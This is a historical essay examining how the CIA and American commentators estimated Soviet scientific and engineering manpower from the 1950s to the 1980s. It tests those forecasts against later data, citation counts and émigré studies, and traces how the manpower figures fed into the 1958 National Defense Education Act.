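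Eisenhower's remark about quality was true of some Soviet scientists and false of others. The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence still thought recent graduates were much better trained than their elders, but it judged the average Soviet scientist or technician less capable than the American one, and the Soviet workforce's overall capacity inferior, largely because it lacked experience. As a description of the people then working in Soviet laboratories, the remark did not match the CIA's assessment.

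### Testing the forecasts

In the March 1956 speech to the Council on Foreign Relations, the CIA speaker forecast that American colleges would graduate about 65,000 people in the physical sciences and engineering in 1960. The National Science Board's figures for that year total 65,302 when mathematics is included.

The speaker's Soviet forecast was less accurate. It predicted about 155,000 Soviet graduates in all scientific fields in 1960, while DeWitt's figure at the end of the decade was 190,000. DeWitt's figure probably includes part-time students, so the error could be smaller than it looks, but nothing here suggests that the CIA was exaggerating Soviet growth.

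Its January 1959 report looked further ahead. It put Soviet scientific and technical professionals at about 1,475,000 in 1957, against 1,330,000 Americans, and expected 2,000,000 against 1,600,000 by 1961. The report's own growth rates don't quite produce these totals. Soviet numbers were growing by 6 to 7 percent a year and American numbers by 3 to 4 percent. Taking the middle of each range gives

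$$1{,}475{,}000 \times 1.065^4 \approx 1{,}900{,}000 \qquad 1{,}330{,}000 \times 1.035^4 \approx 1{,}530{,}000$$

Both forecasts were therefore about 5 percent too high by the report's own reasoning, but correcting them leaves the Soviet lead at about 25 percent.

Six months later, in its July 1959 estimate, the CIA counted 1,748,000 employed Soviet graduates and 1,438,000 American ones, and projected 2,381,000 and 1,739,000 for 1964. Steady growth between those dates would give about 1,980,000 and 1,550,000 in 1961, close to the January forecast.

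This agreement proves little, since the same agency made both forecasts from much the same data. The number of engineers, who made up most of the Soviet total, is a better check. The CIA projected 1,422,000 employed Soviet engineers for 1964, and Soviet yearbooks later reported about 1.6 million for 1965. At the growth rate the CIA was using, its figure for 1965 would have been about 1.53 million. If the two counts cover the same people, the agency slightly underestimated Soviet growth.

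The agency counted engineers well but was not good at predicting what they would achieve. The January 1959 report also forecast Soviet capabilities in each field up to 1967, and these forecasts were most accurate where the analysts could see what the Soviet Union was building.

Particle accelerators are the clearest case. These machines smash subatomic particles together, and physicists rate them by energy, in billions of electronvolts (BeV). In 1959 the Soviet Union had the world's most powerful one, a 10-BeV machine at Dubna. The CIA expected the West to pass it by 1960 or 1961 with two 25-BeV machines. The agency thought the Soviet Union might regain the lead by 1967 if it finished a planned 50-BeV machine and the United States did not soon start on something bigger. Both forecasts were roughly right. European and American machines took the lead in 1959 and 1960, and in 1967 a Soviet accelerator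 of about 70 BeV at Serpukhov became the most powerful in the world.

The CIA's forecast for Soviet electronics was badly wrong. It thought the Soviet Union would probably overcome its lag in printed circuits and miniaturisation by 1960, and might surpass the United States in highly reliable miniature components by 1967. It based this on the priority Soviet leaders gave the field, their spending, and the high rate at which they trained scientists and engineers. By 1967 American companies were mass-producing integrated circuits, and Soviet planners soon decided to copy the design of the American IBM System/360 computer family.

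The forecast for accelerators relied on knowledge of particular machines, while the forecast for electronics relied partly on the supply of trained people. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the number of trained people was weak evidence of what a country would be able to make eight years later.

### Advanced degrees in 1957

According to the same January report, the Soviet Union had about 30 percent more holders of advanced scientific degrees, 78,500 against 61,100. This looks like better evidence of a Soviet lead in research than any count of engineers, since people with research degrees are the most likely to do research.

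Almost all of the Soviet lead came from medicine. The report counts 17,800 advanced degrees in the health sciences for the Soviet Union and about 1,300 for the United States. American doctors usually did research with an ordinary medical degree, which the report leaves out, while Soviet doctors who went into research took a candidate's degree. Without the health sciences, the totals are nearly equal, at 60,700 for the Soviet Union and 59,800 for the United States.

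The Soviet Union had many more engineers with advanced degrees, while the United States led by 32,300 to 18,100 in the physical sciences and by more than two to one in biology. The Soviet lead in engineering was probably real, but at least a third of the Soviet scientists counted in 1957 held jobs that a casual reader would not expect the overall figure to include.

### From "scientific workers" to researchers

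By the 1970s the CIA's estimates of the 1950s were badly out of date, and anyone wanting a newer figure had to start from the official Soviet total of scientific workers. That total passed a million in 1971 and reached 1,223,400 in 1975.

The total was broader than a count of researchers. It included anyone with a research degree or academic title, whatever their job, as well as people doing research in scientific institutions and the teaching staff of higher education. It also covered every field of scholarship, so historians counted as scientific workers alongside rocket designers. According to the CIA, three of the Academy of Sciences' eight subject departments in 1959 dealt with history; language and literature; and philosophy, economics and law.

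Louvan Nolting and Murray Feshbach, who worked on Soviet statistics for the US Census Bureau, did much of the work of making these numbers comparable with American ones. Nolting set out definitions and comparisons in a 1979 paper. The two then published *R & D employment in the U.S.S.R.* (1980) in *Science* and a Census Bureau report, *Statistics on research and development employment in the U.S.S.R.* (1981).

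Any conversion of this kind has to remove the people in the humanities and social sciences, reduce the teachers to full-time equivalents, and decide which engineers belong in the count. The method is easy to follow with a rough calculation of one's own. Let *W* be the official number of scientific workers, *f* the share in natural science and engineering, *s* the share who teach, and *t* the part of a teacher's time that goes to research. The number of full-time researchers is then

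$$R = W \times f \times (1 - s + s\,t)$$

In 1955 the official total was about 224,000, and the CIA counted 175,000 Soviet scientists in research and teaching. If the CIA simply left out the humanities and social sciences, the remaining share, *f*, was about 0.78. Using this value for later years assumes that the mix of subjects stayed the same.

Under the CIA's 1956 rule, *t* is a third. By the agency's figures, nearly half of Soviet scientists worked in higher education, so *s* was about a half. It may well have been lower by the 1970s, because research institutes had expanded so quickly. *R* is 52 percent of the official total if *s* is a half, and 61 percent if *s* is a third.

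The table sets both results beside the National Science Foundation's count of full-time-equivalent scientists and engineers in American R and D.

| Year | Soviet scientific workers | Soviet researchers, low (52%) | Soviet researchers, high (61%) | American researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 927,700 | 482,000 | 566,000 | about 544,000 |
| 1971 | 1,002,900 | 522,000 | 612,000 | about 524,000 |
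| 1972 | 1,056,000 | 549,000 | 644,000 | about 515,000 |
| 1975 | 1,223,400 | 636,000 | 746,000 | about 527,000 |
| 1980 | 1,373,300 | 714,000 | 838,000 | about 651,000 |

The Soviet Union was already ahead in 1970 on the high figure. On the low figure, the two countries were level in 1971 and the Soviet Union pulled ahead in 1972. These dates are rough, since a 10 percent error in either country's total would move them by a few years. But the United States does not stay ahead through the 1970s under any reasonable choice of *s*, partly because American research employment was falling at the time.

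The choice of definition can move the date much further for engineers. Many Soviet engineers worked in design bureaus and factories, designing and testing new products and building prototypes. An American survey would have counted people in the same jobs if they were doing development, but not if they were doing routine production work. Soviet statistics did not draw the line between the two where American surveys did.

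A small change in who counts as a researcher has a large effect on the comparison. On the low figure, the Soviet Union had 62,000 fewer researchers than the United States in 1970. The CIA had expected it to employ 1,422,000 engineers by 1964. If fewer than one in twenty of those were development engineers missing from the official total, adding them would close the gap. If one in ten were, the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States in the 1960s.

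The CIA had faced the same difficulty in estimating spending, because the total depended on where it drew the lines between research, development and production. Its 1956 estimate put Soviet spending on research establishments at about 1 percent of national output. Adding product development, which covered design, testing and prototypes, raised that to about 2 percent. The analysts had no direct figure for product development, so they assumed it cost as much as research, as was roughly true for the American military.

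Leaving out technicians biases the comparison in the other direction. American laboratories gave much of their routine work to technicians without degrees, while the CIA believed that Soviet graduates often did it themselves. A Soviet institute with 100 graduates might therefore get as much research done as an American laboratory with 70 graduates and 30 technicians. Counting only graduates would show a Soviet lead of more than 40 percent, even though the two were equally staffed.

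So the low figures are probably closer to a fair comparison of research staff, while the high ones are closer to a count of the trained people the Soviet state placed in jobs connected with new technology. Even the low figures put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States by the early 1970s, so a prediction in 1956 that it would soon have more researchers would have taken about fifteen years to come true.

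In 1970 about 248,000 Soviet scientific workers, or 27 percent, held a candidate's or doctor's degree. By 1979 the number was about 421,000, or 31 percent. Most Soviet scientific workers therefore had no formal training in research beyond their diploma. This does not show that the Soviet total was inflated, because many American researchers had no doctorate either.

### The alarm of 1979 to 1982

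American worry about Soviet manpower revived just as the new counts were coming out. In a December 1979 report to the National Science Foundation on Soviet mathematics teaching, Izaak Wirszup, a University of Chicago mathematician who followed Soviet schooling closely, warned that the Soviet expansion of schooling was a greater threat to American security than Sputnik had been. He reported that some five million Soviet pupils had left school after two years of calculus, while only about 105,000 American high-school students had taken even one year.

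Wirszup compared a whole Soviet age group with the small minority of American students who had chosen to take calculus. Every Soviet pupil in the upper grades followed the same syllabus. American students who meant to become engineers usually learned calculus in their first year at college, so his American figure left out most of the people who would later use it. A fair comparison would have counted the people in each country who knew calculus at 20.

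A syllabus also records what schools are supposed to teach, and Soviet mathematicians doubted that pupils were learning it. Andrei Kolmogorov, a leading mathematician, had led the reform that produced the courses. In December 1978, a year before Wirszup's report, the mathematicians of the Soviet Academy of Sciences declared the new curriculum and textbooks unsatisfactory. In 1980 Lev Pontryagin, another leading mathematician, attacked them in the Communist Party's main journal.

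Wirszup was right that ordinary American pupils studied much less mathematics than Soviet ones. A country that teaches everyone some calculus will also find talent it would miss if only volunteers studied it. His findings were a good reason to improve American schools but weak evidence about Soviet research, because a pupil who learns calculus at 16 still needs a diploma, usually a research degree, and then a job in a well-run institute before that calculus contributes to a new weapon or machine.

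*The Science Race* (1982), by Catherine Ailes and Francis Rushing, compared how the two countries trained scientists and engineers and how they used them. Both comparisons are needed, because data on schools and graduates are evidence of what a country could do later, while data on employment are evidence of what it is doing now.

The trend in employment had also changed. The official Soviet total grew 5.7 percent a year from 1970 to 1975, 2.3 percent a year from 1975 to 1980, and 1.5 percent a year from 1980 to 1986, when it reached 1,500,500. American research employment had stopped falling and grew more than 4 percent a year in the late 1970s. From 1975 to 1980, the Soviet lead shrank from 21 percent to 10 percent on the low conversion and from 42 percent to 29 percent on the high one.

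The alarm came about ten years after the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States, when the Soviet lead was shrinking. Even a shrinking lead in researchers could matter if they worked mainly on weapons, so the worry was not necessarily foolish. But anyone who extrapolated the trend from the early 1970s would have expected the lead to keep widening, much as forecasters in the 1950s had extrapolated from the American slump after 1950.

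The pupils Wirszup wrote about could not have changed the balance of researchers for years. Someone who left a Soviet school in 1980 would have finished a diploma in about 1985 and a candidate's degree in 1988 at the earliest. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, when the generation he had warned about was only starting careers in research.

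## What Soviet science produced

Soviet statisticians reported in their yearbooks for many years that a quarter of the world's researchers worked in the Soviet Union. Eugene Garfield, the American who created the Science Citation Index, reported in *The Russians Are Coming! Part 1. Red-Hot 100 Soviet Scientists, 1973-1988* (1990) that Soviet institutions produced about 4 percent of the world's cited papers. Without correction, these figures exaggerate how poorly the number of researchers predicts scientific output, but a large gap remains after correcting them.

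### Papers and citations

The Science Citation Index is a database of journal articles and the references between them. Among its 4.5 million papers from 1973 to 1988 that were cited at least once, Garfield found 180,000 with a Soviet address. Only 892 of these, about one in 200, had 50 or more citations.

Soviet papers were less likely than others to be cited. Including the 3.83 million items with no citations, the index took in about 520,000 items a year. In *Are Soviet Scientists Publishing Abroad?*, Pendlebury counted 29,300 Soviet articles in 1984 and 33,400 in 1987, or about 6 percent of that intake. Assuming 30,000 Soviet articles a year, fewer than four in ten had been cited by the end of the period, compared with 54 percent of all items.

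American scientists wrote 35 percent of the articles in core journals in 1982, according to the National Science Board's *Science Indicators* (1985). If the low estimate of the Soviet total is right, the two countries had roughly equal numbers of researchers in 1980, so the average American researcher published about six times as much as the average Soviet researcher. This ratio is rough because the American and Soviet shares come from different sets of journals.

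Part of the gap comes from how Garfield's company chose journals. In 1989 its index covered more than 3,200 journals, 127 of them Soviet. Soviet scientists published 83 percent of their indexed articles in Soviet journals, so their total depended heavily on how many of those journals the company included. Russian counts still vary with the database. Moed, Markusova and Akoev (2018), in *Trends in Russian research output indexed in Scopus and Web of Science*, found 74,697 Russian documents for 2016 in one database and 54,669 in the other. For articles and reviews written in Russian, the larger count was more than seven times the smaller. Garfield acknowledged the problem with his own index in *Citation Classics*, a recorded interview, saying that leading Soviet scientists might have compared badly with Americans "because of our bias". But even if fuller coverage had doubled the Soviet count,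 American researchers would still have published about three times as much per person.

Garfield could also identify a Soviet paper only by its address, and many Soviet papers had none. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist and historian of science working in London, told him that secret institutes had no public address beyond a post-office box. The plutonium complex near Kyshtym, with about 100,000 residents, had the address Chelyabinsk-40. Garfield's method also missed some open research. When the Soviet mathematician Ludwig Faddeev published a paper while working in Pisa, the index did not count it as Soviet. The paper went on to collect nearly 160 citations.

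Soviet citation habits, by contrast, could inflate a scientist's count. Medvedev noticed that for most of Garfield's 100 most-cited Soviet scientists, most citations came from Soviet publications. Authors felt obliged to cite influential people, and journals would consider a paper only with a formal letter from the institute's director. The list included the minister of health, whose citations in 1988 Medvedev attributed largely to his office.

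The list is better evidence of which fields were strong. Physicists filled 35 of the 100 places, although life scientists normally dominate such lists. The theoretical physicist Alexander Polyakov had only 20 papers in the file, averaging 199 citations each.

### Prizes, patents and computers

Garfield counted ten Soviet Nobel laureates by 1990, seven of them in physics. American scientists had won well over a hundred prizes in the natural sciences. Nobel prizes recognise the very best work, sometimes decades later. Zhores Alferov (2000), Vitaly Ginzburg and Alexei Abrikosov (2003) and Alexei Ekimov (2023) won for work they had done in the Soviet Union. The prizes also leave out mathematics, in which Soviet citizens had won three Fields Medals by 1990.

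Patents are a worse measure because Soviet inventors had little reason to file abroad. They normally received an inventor's certificate, which paid a reward and left the rights with the state. The American patent office granted them a few hundred patents a year at most in the 1970s and 1980s, against tens of thousands for Americans. Licences give a slightly better impression of Soviet technology. In 1975 Texas Utilities bought the rights to a Soviet method of turning coal into gas underground. Surgical staplers reached American hospitals after the surgeon Mark Ravitch brought one home from the Soviet Union in 1958, and an American company built a large business on improved versions.

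In computing, analysts measured how many years the Soviet Union was behind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988), which summarises a report to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, gives an American lead of seven to twelve years in mainframes, supercomputers, software and computer-controlled machine tools. Soviet engineers took longer to copy an IBM computer than IBM had taken to develop it. A lag in years compares only the best machines each country could make, not how many it made or how often they broke down, and the Soviet Union was probably further behind on both.

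Soviet economic growth also fits the manpower argument poorly. Output grew 4 percent a year between 1969 and 1975 but 2 percent a year between 1975 and 1985, while the number of scientific workers kept rising. Growth also depends on labour, oil, harvests and investment, all of which were going badly, so these figures cannot isolate the contribution of research. They do show that a larger research workforce was not enough to keep the economy growing quickly.

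### The CIA's study of 1985

The CIA's National Intelligence Estimate *The Future of Soviet Science* (November 1985) examined why Soviet science was strong in some places and weak in others. Analysts relied mainly on interviews with nearly 100 American scientists who knew Soviet colleagues or their work. They compared the interviews with Soviet émigrés' accounts and earlier surveys.

They judged the best Soviet theorists equal to Western ones in every field of physical science, and perhaps better in a few, such as turbulence and laser physics. The best experimentalists were just as good intellectually but had far worse equipment. In some institutes as many as half the staff built and maintained instruments, which American laboratories usually bought from private companies. The standard scientific computer, the BESM-6, was about as powerful as a common American personal computer. One American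 who chaired a conference in the Soviet Union learned that the host institute's five-year plan did not include enough paper to print the proceedings.

A Soviet institute with 1,000 people might have had only 500 doing what an American would call research. This affects whether Soviet and American staff counts are comparable as much as whether they are relevant.

The CIA also reported two observations that come close to testing whether equipment was the problem. Certain institutes published markedly more after they obtained Western instruments, and Soviet experimentalists who joined international projects soon became full contributors, even on machines they had never used. Both suggest that Soviet scientists were capable but poorly equipped. The evidence is weak, though. The estimate gives no numbers, the institutes that managed to buy Western instruments were probably the best connected, and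 the scientists the state allowed to travel were an unusual group.

Soviet science suffered from rigid control and poor communication as well as poor equipment. An institute's director could hold the post for life and decide what everyone worked on. One director, V. V. Belousov, suppressed research on plate tectonics. Scientists needed a supervisor's permission each time they used a photocopier, and some did not know about relevant work elsewhere in their own institute. Soviet physicists conceived the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device for controlled nuclear fusion, but Western laboratories developed it further.

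The analysts acknowledged that they had studied mainly the physical sciences, and mainly the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which employed only about 4 percent of the country's scientific workers. Their list of subjects for further study included chemistry, biology, Soviet spending on each field, and how far secrecy and deception might be distorting the American view. The last of these is the most serious, because it could have affected everything else in the estimate.

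The forecasts were poor. The analysts expected slow improvement over two decades and wrote that "a vast opening up of communications is almost inconceivable". Within about four years the Soviet parliament had legalised private photocopiers, and within about six the Soviet Union had dissolved. The analysts expected secrecy to last because controlling information mattered so much to the Soviet state. They were right about the importance of that control, which may help explain why the state did not last long after communications opened up.

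### What opened after 1988

Once Soviet scientists could speak more freely, they largely confirmed the CIA's description. Pendlebury, in *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science* (1990), reported that they named the lack of laboratory equipment and computers as perhaps their greatest obstacle. Soviet newspapers had also complained about engineers spending their days on drafting and paperwork that needed no diploma. Institutes regularly sent their staff to help with the potato harvest.

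Pay also suggests that Soviet industry did not badly need its additional engineers. Soviet yearbooks show that engineers and technical staff in industry earned about 2.1 times as much as manual workers in 1940, 1.5 times as much in 1960 and 1.1 times as much by the mid-1980s. The state set these wages, so they are not market prices, but planners would have had a strong reason to stop the decline if the need had been pressing.

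Soviet economic statistics also turned out to be less reliable than they had looked. In 1987 the economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published an article arguing that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, compared with about 90-fold in the official figures. American estimates of Soviet growth were already far below the official ones, so the article was a bigger shock in Moscow than in Washington.

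In 1989 the Soviet government announced that it was spending 15.3 billion rubles on military research and development. Garfield puts civilian research in that year's state budget at 7.3 billion. By these figures, the military's share of research spending was 68 percent, close to the two thirds that the CIA had estimated in 1959. The match may be partly luck, since industry also paid for research outside the state budget and the military figure may have been too low.

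Some of what emerged raised estimates of Soviet ability. Soviet engineers had built rocket engines that burned their propellants in an oxygen-rich closed cycle, an approach American designers had largely given up on because hot oxygen attacks metal. In 2000 an American Atlas rocket flew on an engine developed from these, the Russian RD-180. This work could never have shown up in citation counts. According to Medvedev, Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space programme, was anonymous until he died.

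The secret programmes also had failures, including an attempt to land people on the Moon, which the Soviet press disclosed in 1989. The giant N1 rocket built for the attempt failed in all four launches between 1969 and 1972. Its engines were among the best in the world, but its builders had no stand where they could test-fire the complete first stage with all 30 engines running.

The largest surprise was in biology, where a secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1985 the CIA rated Soviet molecular biology well behind the West's but noticed heavy investment in it, which it connected with possible uses in agriculture and with the influence of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice president of the Academy. Ovchinnikov had also promoted the weapons programme, which Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its institute directors, described after defecting to Britain in 1989. The programme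 did not make Soviet molecular biology good, but anyone who judged Soviet biologists by their published papers would have missed their most dangerous work.

### Graham on inventions that did not spread

Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science at MIT, argued in *Lonely Ideas* (2013) that Russians had been excellent inventors for centuries but bad at turning inventions into products that people bought. Pavel Yablochkov's electric lamps lit streets in Paris in the 1870s, but he could not build a lasting business in Russia. Two Soviet physicists shared a Nobel prize for the laser, but the Soviet Union never became a major seller of lasers. He blamed the society around the inventor, which lacked investors, secure property, courts that protected patents, freedom to move, and respect for people who made money from ideas. On this view, training more scientists would have produced more inventions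 without adding much to the economy.

The Soviet Union had the equipment to cast steel continuously, and its engineers were among the first to do so on an industrial scale, in the 1950s. By 1985, however, Soviet mills cast about a seventh of their steel this way, while Japanese mills cast about nine tenths.

Soviet factory managers slowed the spread of inventions, even though an inventor's certificate let any Soviet enterprise use the invention, which should have made ideas spread faster than under American patents. The CIA described managers who ignored orders to introduce new processes because stopping a production line meant missing the quota in the current plan. Managers gained little if a new process succeeded and lost a bonus if it failed.

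Graham's evidence is weakened by his choice of inventions that became famous for failing to spread, and other countries have such stories too. His argument also doesn't easily explain Soviet weapons, which moved from design to production under the same laws and in the same culture. The armed forces could refuse weapons and placed inspectors in the factories, and design bureaus competed for contracts. This suggests that the incentives in civilian industry mattered more than long-standing features of Russian culture, although the weapons bureaus also got the best people and materials.

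### Soviet mathematicians in America

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of quality because mathematicians need little equipment. After the Soviet Union dissolved, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, over 300 to the United States. Harsh discrimination had already pushed others out. Meyer (1985), in *Unclassified Version of NIE on "The Future of Soviet Science"*, a draft for public release, reported that Soviet technical schools were systematically turning away able Jewish applicants, especially in mathematics.

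In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected American ones. Mathematicians in the two countries had worked largely apart for decades and specialised in different fields. Borjas and Doran therefore compared, before and after 1992, Americans whose fields overlapped heavily with Soviet work and Americans whose fields Soviet mathematicians had neglected. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the difference in how they changed measures the effect of the newcomers.

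American mathematicians whose fields overlapped with those of the Soviet émigrés published less after the émigrés arrived. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly successful paper. The émigrés' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

This is strong evidence that the best Soviet mathematicians were as good as their reputation, since weak ones would not have displaced Americans. It is weaker evidence about the average Soviet mathematician, because the émigrés had published and been cited far more than the colleagues who stayed.

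The finding also weakens the general claim that more scientists produce more science. The United States received hundreds of excellent mathematicians trained at Soviet expense, but its mathematical output did not grow much. Borjas and Doran argue that university posts and space in good journals were limited, so newcomers competed for them with the mathematicians already there. One can object that papers and citations are a narrow measure and that new ideas may take longer than the study's period to show results. I find the objection reasonable, but it would need evidence of its own.

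### Which explanation fits best

Poor quality is least convincing as an explanation at the top of the profession, where Soviet theorists matched Western ones and Soviet mathematicians succeeded abroad. There is much less evidence about the hundreds of thousands of ordinary researchers and engineers, many of whom had studied by post. The CIA thought that many junior scientists did routine work, such as measuring the properties of arbitrary mixtures of materials, one after another, and that university graduates needed substantial retraining before they were useful in an institute. Quality may have been a serious problem among these ordinary researchers and engineers, but nobody ran a test like Borjas and Doran's on them.

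A shortage of instruments and computers best explains why Soviet science was stronger in theory, which needed little equipment, than in experiment. The weakest fields were those that depended on good vacuum pumps, computers or pure biochemicals. But the shortage can't explain why Soviet industry mostly didn't use continuous casting, even though it knew how.

Weak incentives explain the casting and much of the shortage of instruments, since no Soviet firm could grow rich by selling a better spectrometer. They explain less well why physics did so much better than biology under the same system. Medvedev argued that Stalin gave physicists almost unlimited money to build the bomb and mostly spared them the ideological interference that wrecked Soviet genetics. The American chemist Roald Hoffmann pointed out to Garfield that great Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau and Pyotr Kapitza were already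 eminent before the Second World War, so military money cannot be the full explanation.

The Soviet focus on military research explains the rockets and some of the shortfall in published papers. But the United States also spent heavily on weapons, with defence taking 70 percent of the federal research budget by 1985. The Soviet armed forces also badly wanted good computers and did not get them. A CIA analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine said that the combination of precision machine tools and microelectronics had not fully reached even the Soviet defence industries.

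Poor incentives and missing equipment together fit the evidence best, with military priorities determining which fields escaped the worst of both. The evidence cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the same planning system produced all of them. Comparisons with émigrés do not separate the factors, because émigrés gained better equipment, pay, colleagues and freedom at once. Nor do the years after 1991, when Russian laboratories lost most of their funding just as censorship and central planning ended.

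## How the numbers reached Congress and the National Defense Education Act

By 1958, members of Congress had been hearing for about three years that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. They could not have known how little the Soviet economy would gain from its extra engineers. Kaiser traced this ratio from DeWitt's tables to the National Defense Education Act and compared its spread to a speculative bubble. He took the idea from the economist Robert Shiller, who uses the term for a period when investors' enthusiasm keeps prices high without any consistent estimate of value. In Shiller's account, commentators first hype an asset, then some event amplifies the hype, and finally feedback sets in as rising prices attract buyers who push prices higher.

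### Hype, 1954 to 1956

DeWitt published a four-page preview of his first book in the journal *Science* in 1954. On 7 November the New York Times covered it on the front page under the headline "Russia Is Overtaking U.S. in Training of Technicians". A year later the Washington Post ran the headline "Red Technical Graduates Are Double Those in U.S." Officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission quoted the ratio in speeches and testimony. According to the University of Oregon's *Science and National Identity*, a 1956 photo essay in Life magazine reported that Russia was producing "nearly twice as many scientists and engineers". That November Parents' Magazine ran an article on the coming "brains race", which Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* includes among its exhibits.

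Journalists did not invent these numbers. The ratio in Life was close to the CIA's ratio for engineering and the physical sciences in 1954, and the ratio for engineers alone was higher. But the headlines left out DeWitt's caveats, and "technicians", "technical graduates" and "scientists and engineers" are different groups, which a reader who saw all three phrases within two years would reasonably have taken for the same people.

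Three years of alarm led to no legislation, and Congress did not approve the crash programme that Price requested early in 1956. The hype also did little for physics at first. The number of physics doctorates awarded each year had shot up after the war but was flat in the mid-1950s.

### Sputnik and the physicists

Five days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, Eisenhower told a hostile news conference that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017). He had good reason to be calm, because photographs from secret U-2 flights had shown him that the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, despite claims of a missile gap. He could not publish the photographs without admitting that American planes were violating Soviet airspace, so the public could judge only by the satellite. Gallup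 soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and long-distance rockets. Eisenhower's popularity fell from almost 80 percent in late 1956 to 50 percent a year later.

Many scientists were calm too. *The Challenge of Sputnik* (1958), in Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science, reported that Sputnik shocked them no more than a home team's defeat at football. But leading physicists also saw that the public's alarm could help science. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, had been friends with Eisenhower since Eisenhower was the university's president. Rabi chaired the government's Science Advisory Committee and led it into the Oval Office on 15 October. According to Kaiser, Rabi pressed the president to use Sputnik as a pretext for training more scientists, and the notes of the meeting suggest that Rabi or some of his colleagues did not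 believe in a manpower gap.

The participants sound more worried than that in the minutes quoted in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007). Eisenhower asked whether the Soviet Union was outdistancing American science. Rabi replied that the United States still had some advantages, but that the Soviets had "picked up tremendous momentum" and could soon pull ahead unless Americans acted vigorously. Edwin Land, the president of Polaroid, said the Soviet Union was teaching its young people to enjoy science, and asked Eisenhower to inspire young Americans. James Killian, the president of MIT, thought leadership was needed more than money.

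Rabi could have believed both that there was no gap yet and that one was coming, in which case "pretext" is too strong a word. Rigden quotes only parts of the minutes, so Kaiser may be relying on other parts. Either way, the meeting's direct results had little to do with students. Eisenhower appointed Killian as his first science adviser on 7 November and gave the scientists a committee that reported to him. Earlier that year, Rabi had complained to the White House about research money because the secretary of defense had cut basic research by 10 percent.

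Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, had students in mind when he wrote to colleagues on 4 December 1957 that Sputnik was an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to "influence public opinion greatly". Kaiser found the memorandum in the institute's archives.

Hans Bethe, a past president of the American Physical Society, had been at the October meeting and gave radio talks about what Sputnik meant. He pencilled questions on his typescripts about what the ratio of two to three times was based on and how it had been computed, but he broadcast it anyway. The answers were in DeWitt's book, which was not secret, and Bethe was exceptionally good at checking calculations. He may have left the number unchecked because every official was using it and it supported a policy he already favoured.

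Kaiser does not accuse the physicists of acting improperly, since lobbying for physics was part of their job. That seems fair to Hutchisson but a little generous to Bethe, because his listeners presumably assumed that a physicist of his standing knew where his numbers came from.

### A president who doubted the satellite but not the count

Eisenhower was sceptical about Sputnik but not about the manpower problem. On 31 October he said he was "shocked" by the shortcomings of American education. In Oklahoma City two weeks later, he gave the country the Soviet headcount and said his scientific advisers considered the trend the most critical problem of all, ahead of producing missiles. But he also said that the United States did considerably more basic research than any other country, and that its quality was at least equal.

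Eisenhower was more sceptical about the remedy. He said the federal government could deal with only part of the problem, and asked every school board and parents' association to examine its own school's curriculum. At the end of December his Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed an emergency programme of testing, scholarships and better teaching, but insisted that the main support for education must still come from states, towns and private sources. In his *Statement by the President on the National Defense Education Bill*, issued while Congress was considering the bill, he asked legislators to keep the programme short and to pay scholarship money only to students who needed it.

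### What the Act paid for

Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both Alabama Democrats, sponsored the legislation. In *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (15 July 1958), the House Committee on Education and Labor put the cost at $840 million over four years, plus $230 million to wind the programmes down. This is the source of the usual figure of about $1 billion. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) quotes $10 billion, which is far too high unless it is in much later dollars. At $210 million a year, the bill would have cost about 0.5% of what Eisenhower said the country was spending on defence.

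| Programme | The House committee's plan | The committee's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate scholarships | About 23,000 new awards a year | Able pupils were ending their education too early |
| Student loans | About 83,000 borrowers in the first year, then 125,000 a year | Colleges with 30 percent of full-time students had no loan funds |
| School equipment and supervision | $65 million a year for science, mathematics and modern languages | Schools lacked laboratories and equipment |
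| Graduate fellowships | 5,500 over four years | Colleges were short of teachers |
| Testing and guidance | $21 million a year | About half of the ablest pupils stopped short of their potential |
| Language institutes and centres | 19 in the first year, more later | Few Americans abroad spoke the local language, while Soviet envoys did |

Congress dropped the scholarships and passed the other programmes, with some changes to the amounts. Eisenhower signed the law on 2 September, 333 days after Sputnik's launch. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act* (1958), he regretted the loss of the scholarships and called the law "an emergency undertaking to be terminated after four years".

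Several of the claims that historians make about the Act need adjusting against the committee's figures. Kaiser writes that it funded half a million undergraduate fellowships in its first four years. Since Congress had refused to fund undergraduate scholarships, these must be loans, and the committee's forecast of borrowers adds up to nearly the same number:

$$83{,}000 + 3 \times 125{,}000 = 458{,}000$$

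Kaiser counts 7,000 graduate fellowships under the Act in four years, or 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, so he concludes that the Act immediately raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences by 70 percent.

But the committee planned only 5,500 fellowships in four years. One more year at the planned rate of 1,500 would bring the total to 7,000, so Kaiser's figure may cover five years. The comparison with 2,500 doctorates also assumes that every fellow studied engineering, mathematics or physical science. The fellowships were for people who intended to teach any subject in college, and the committee wrote that it did not want one field to grow at the expense of another. The same document gives about 9,000 doctorates a year in all fields, so 1,500 fellowships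 a year would be an increase of about 17 percent. The effect on the sciences lies between 17 and 70 percent, depending on how many of the fellows were scientists.

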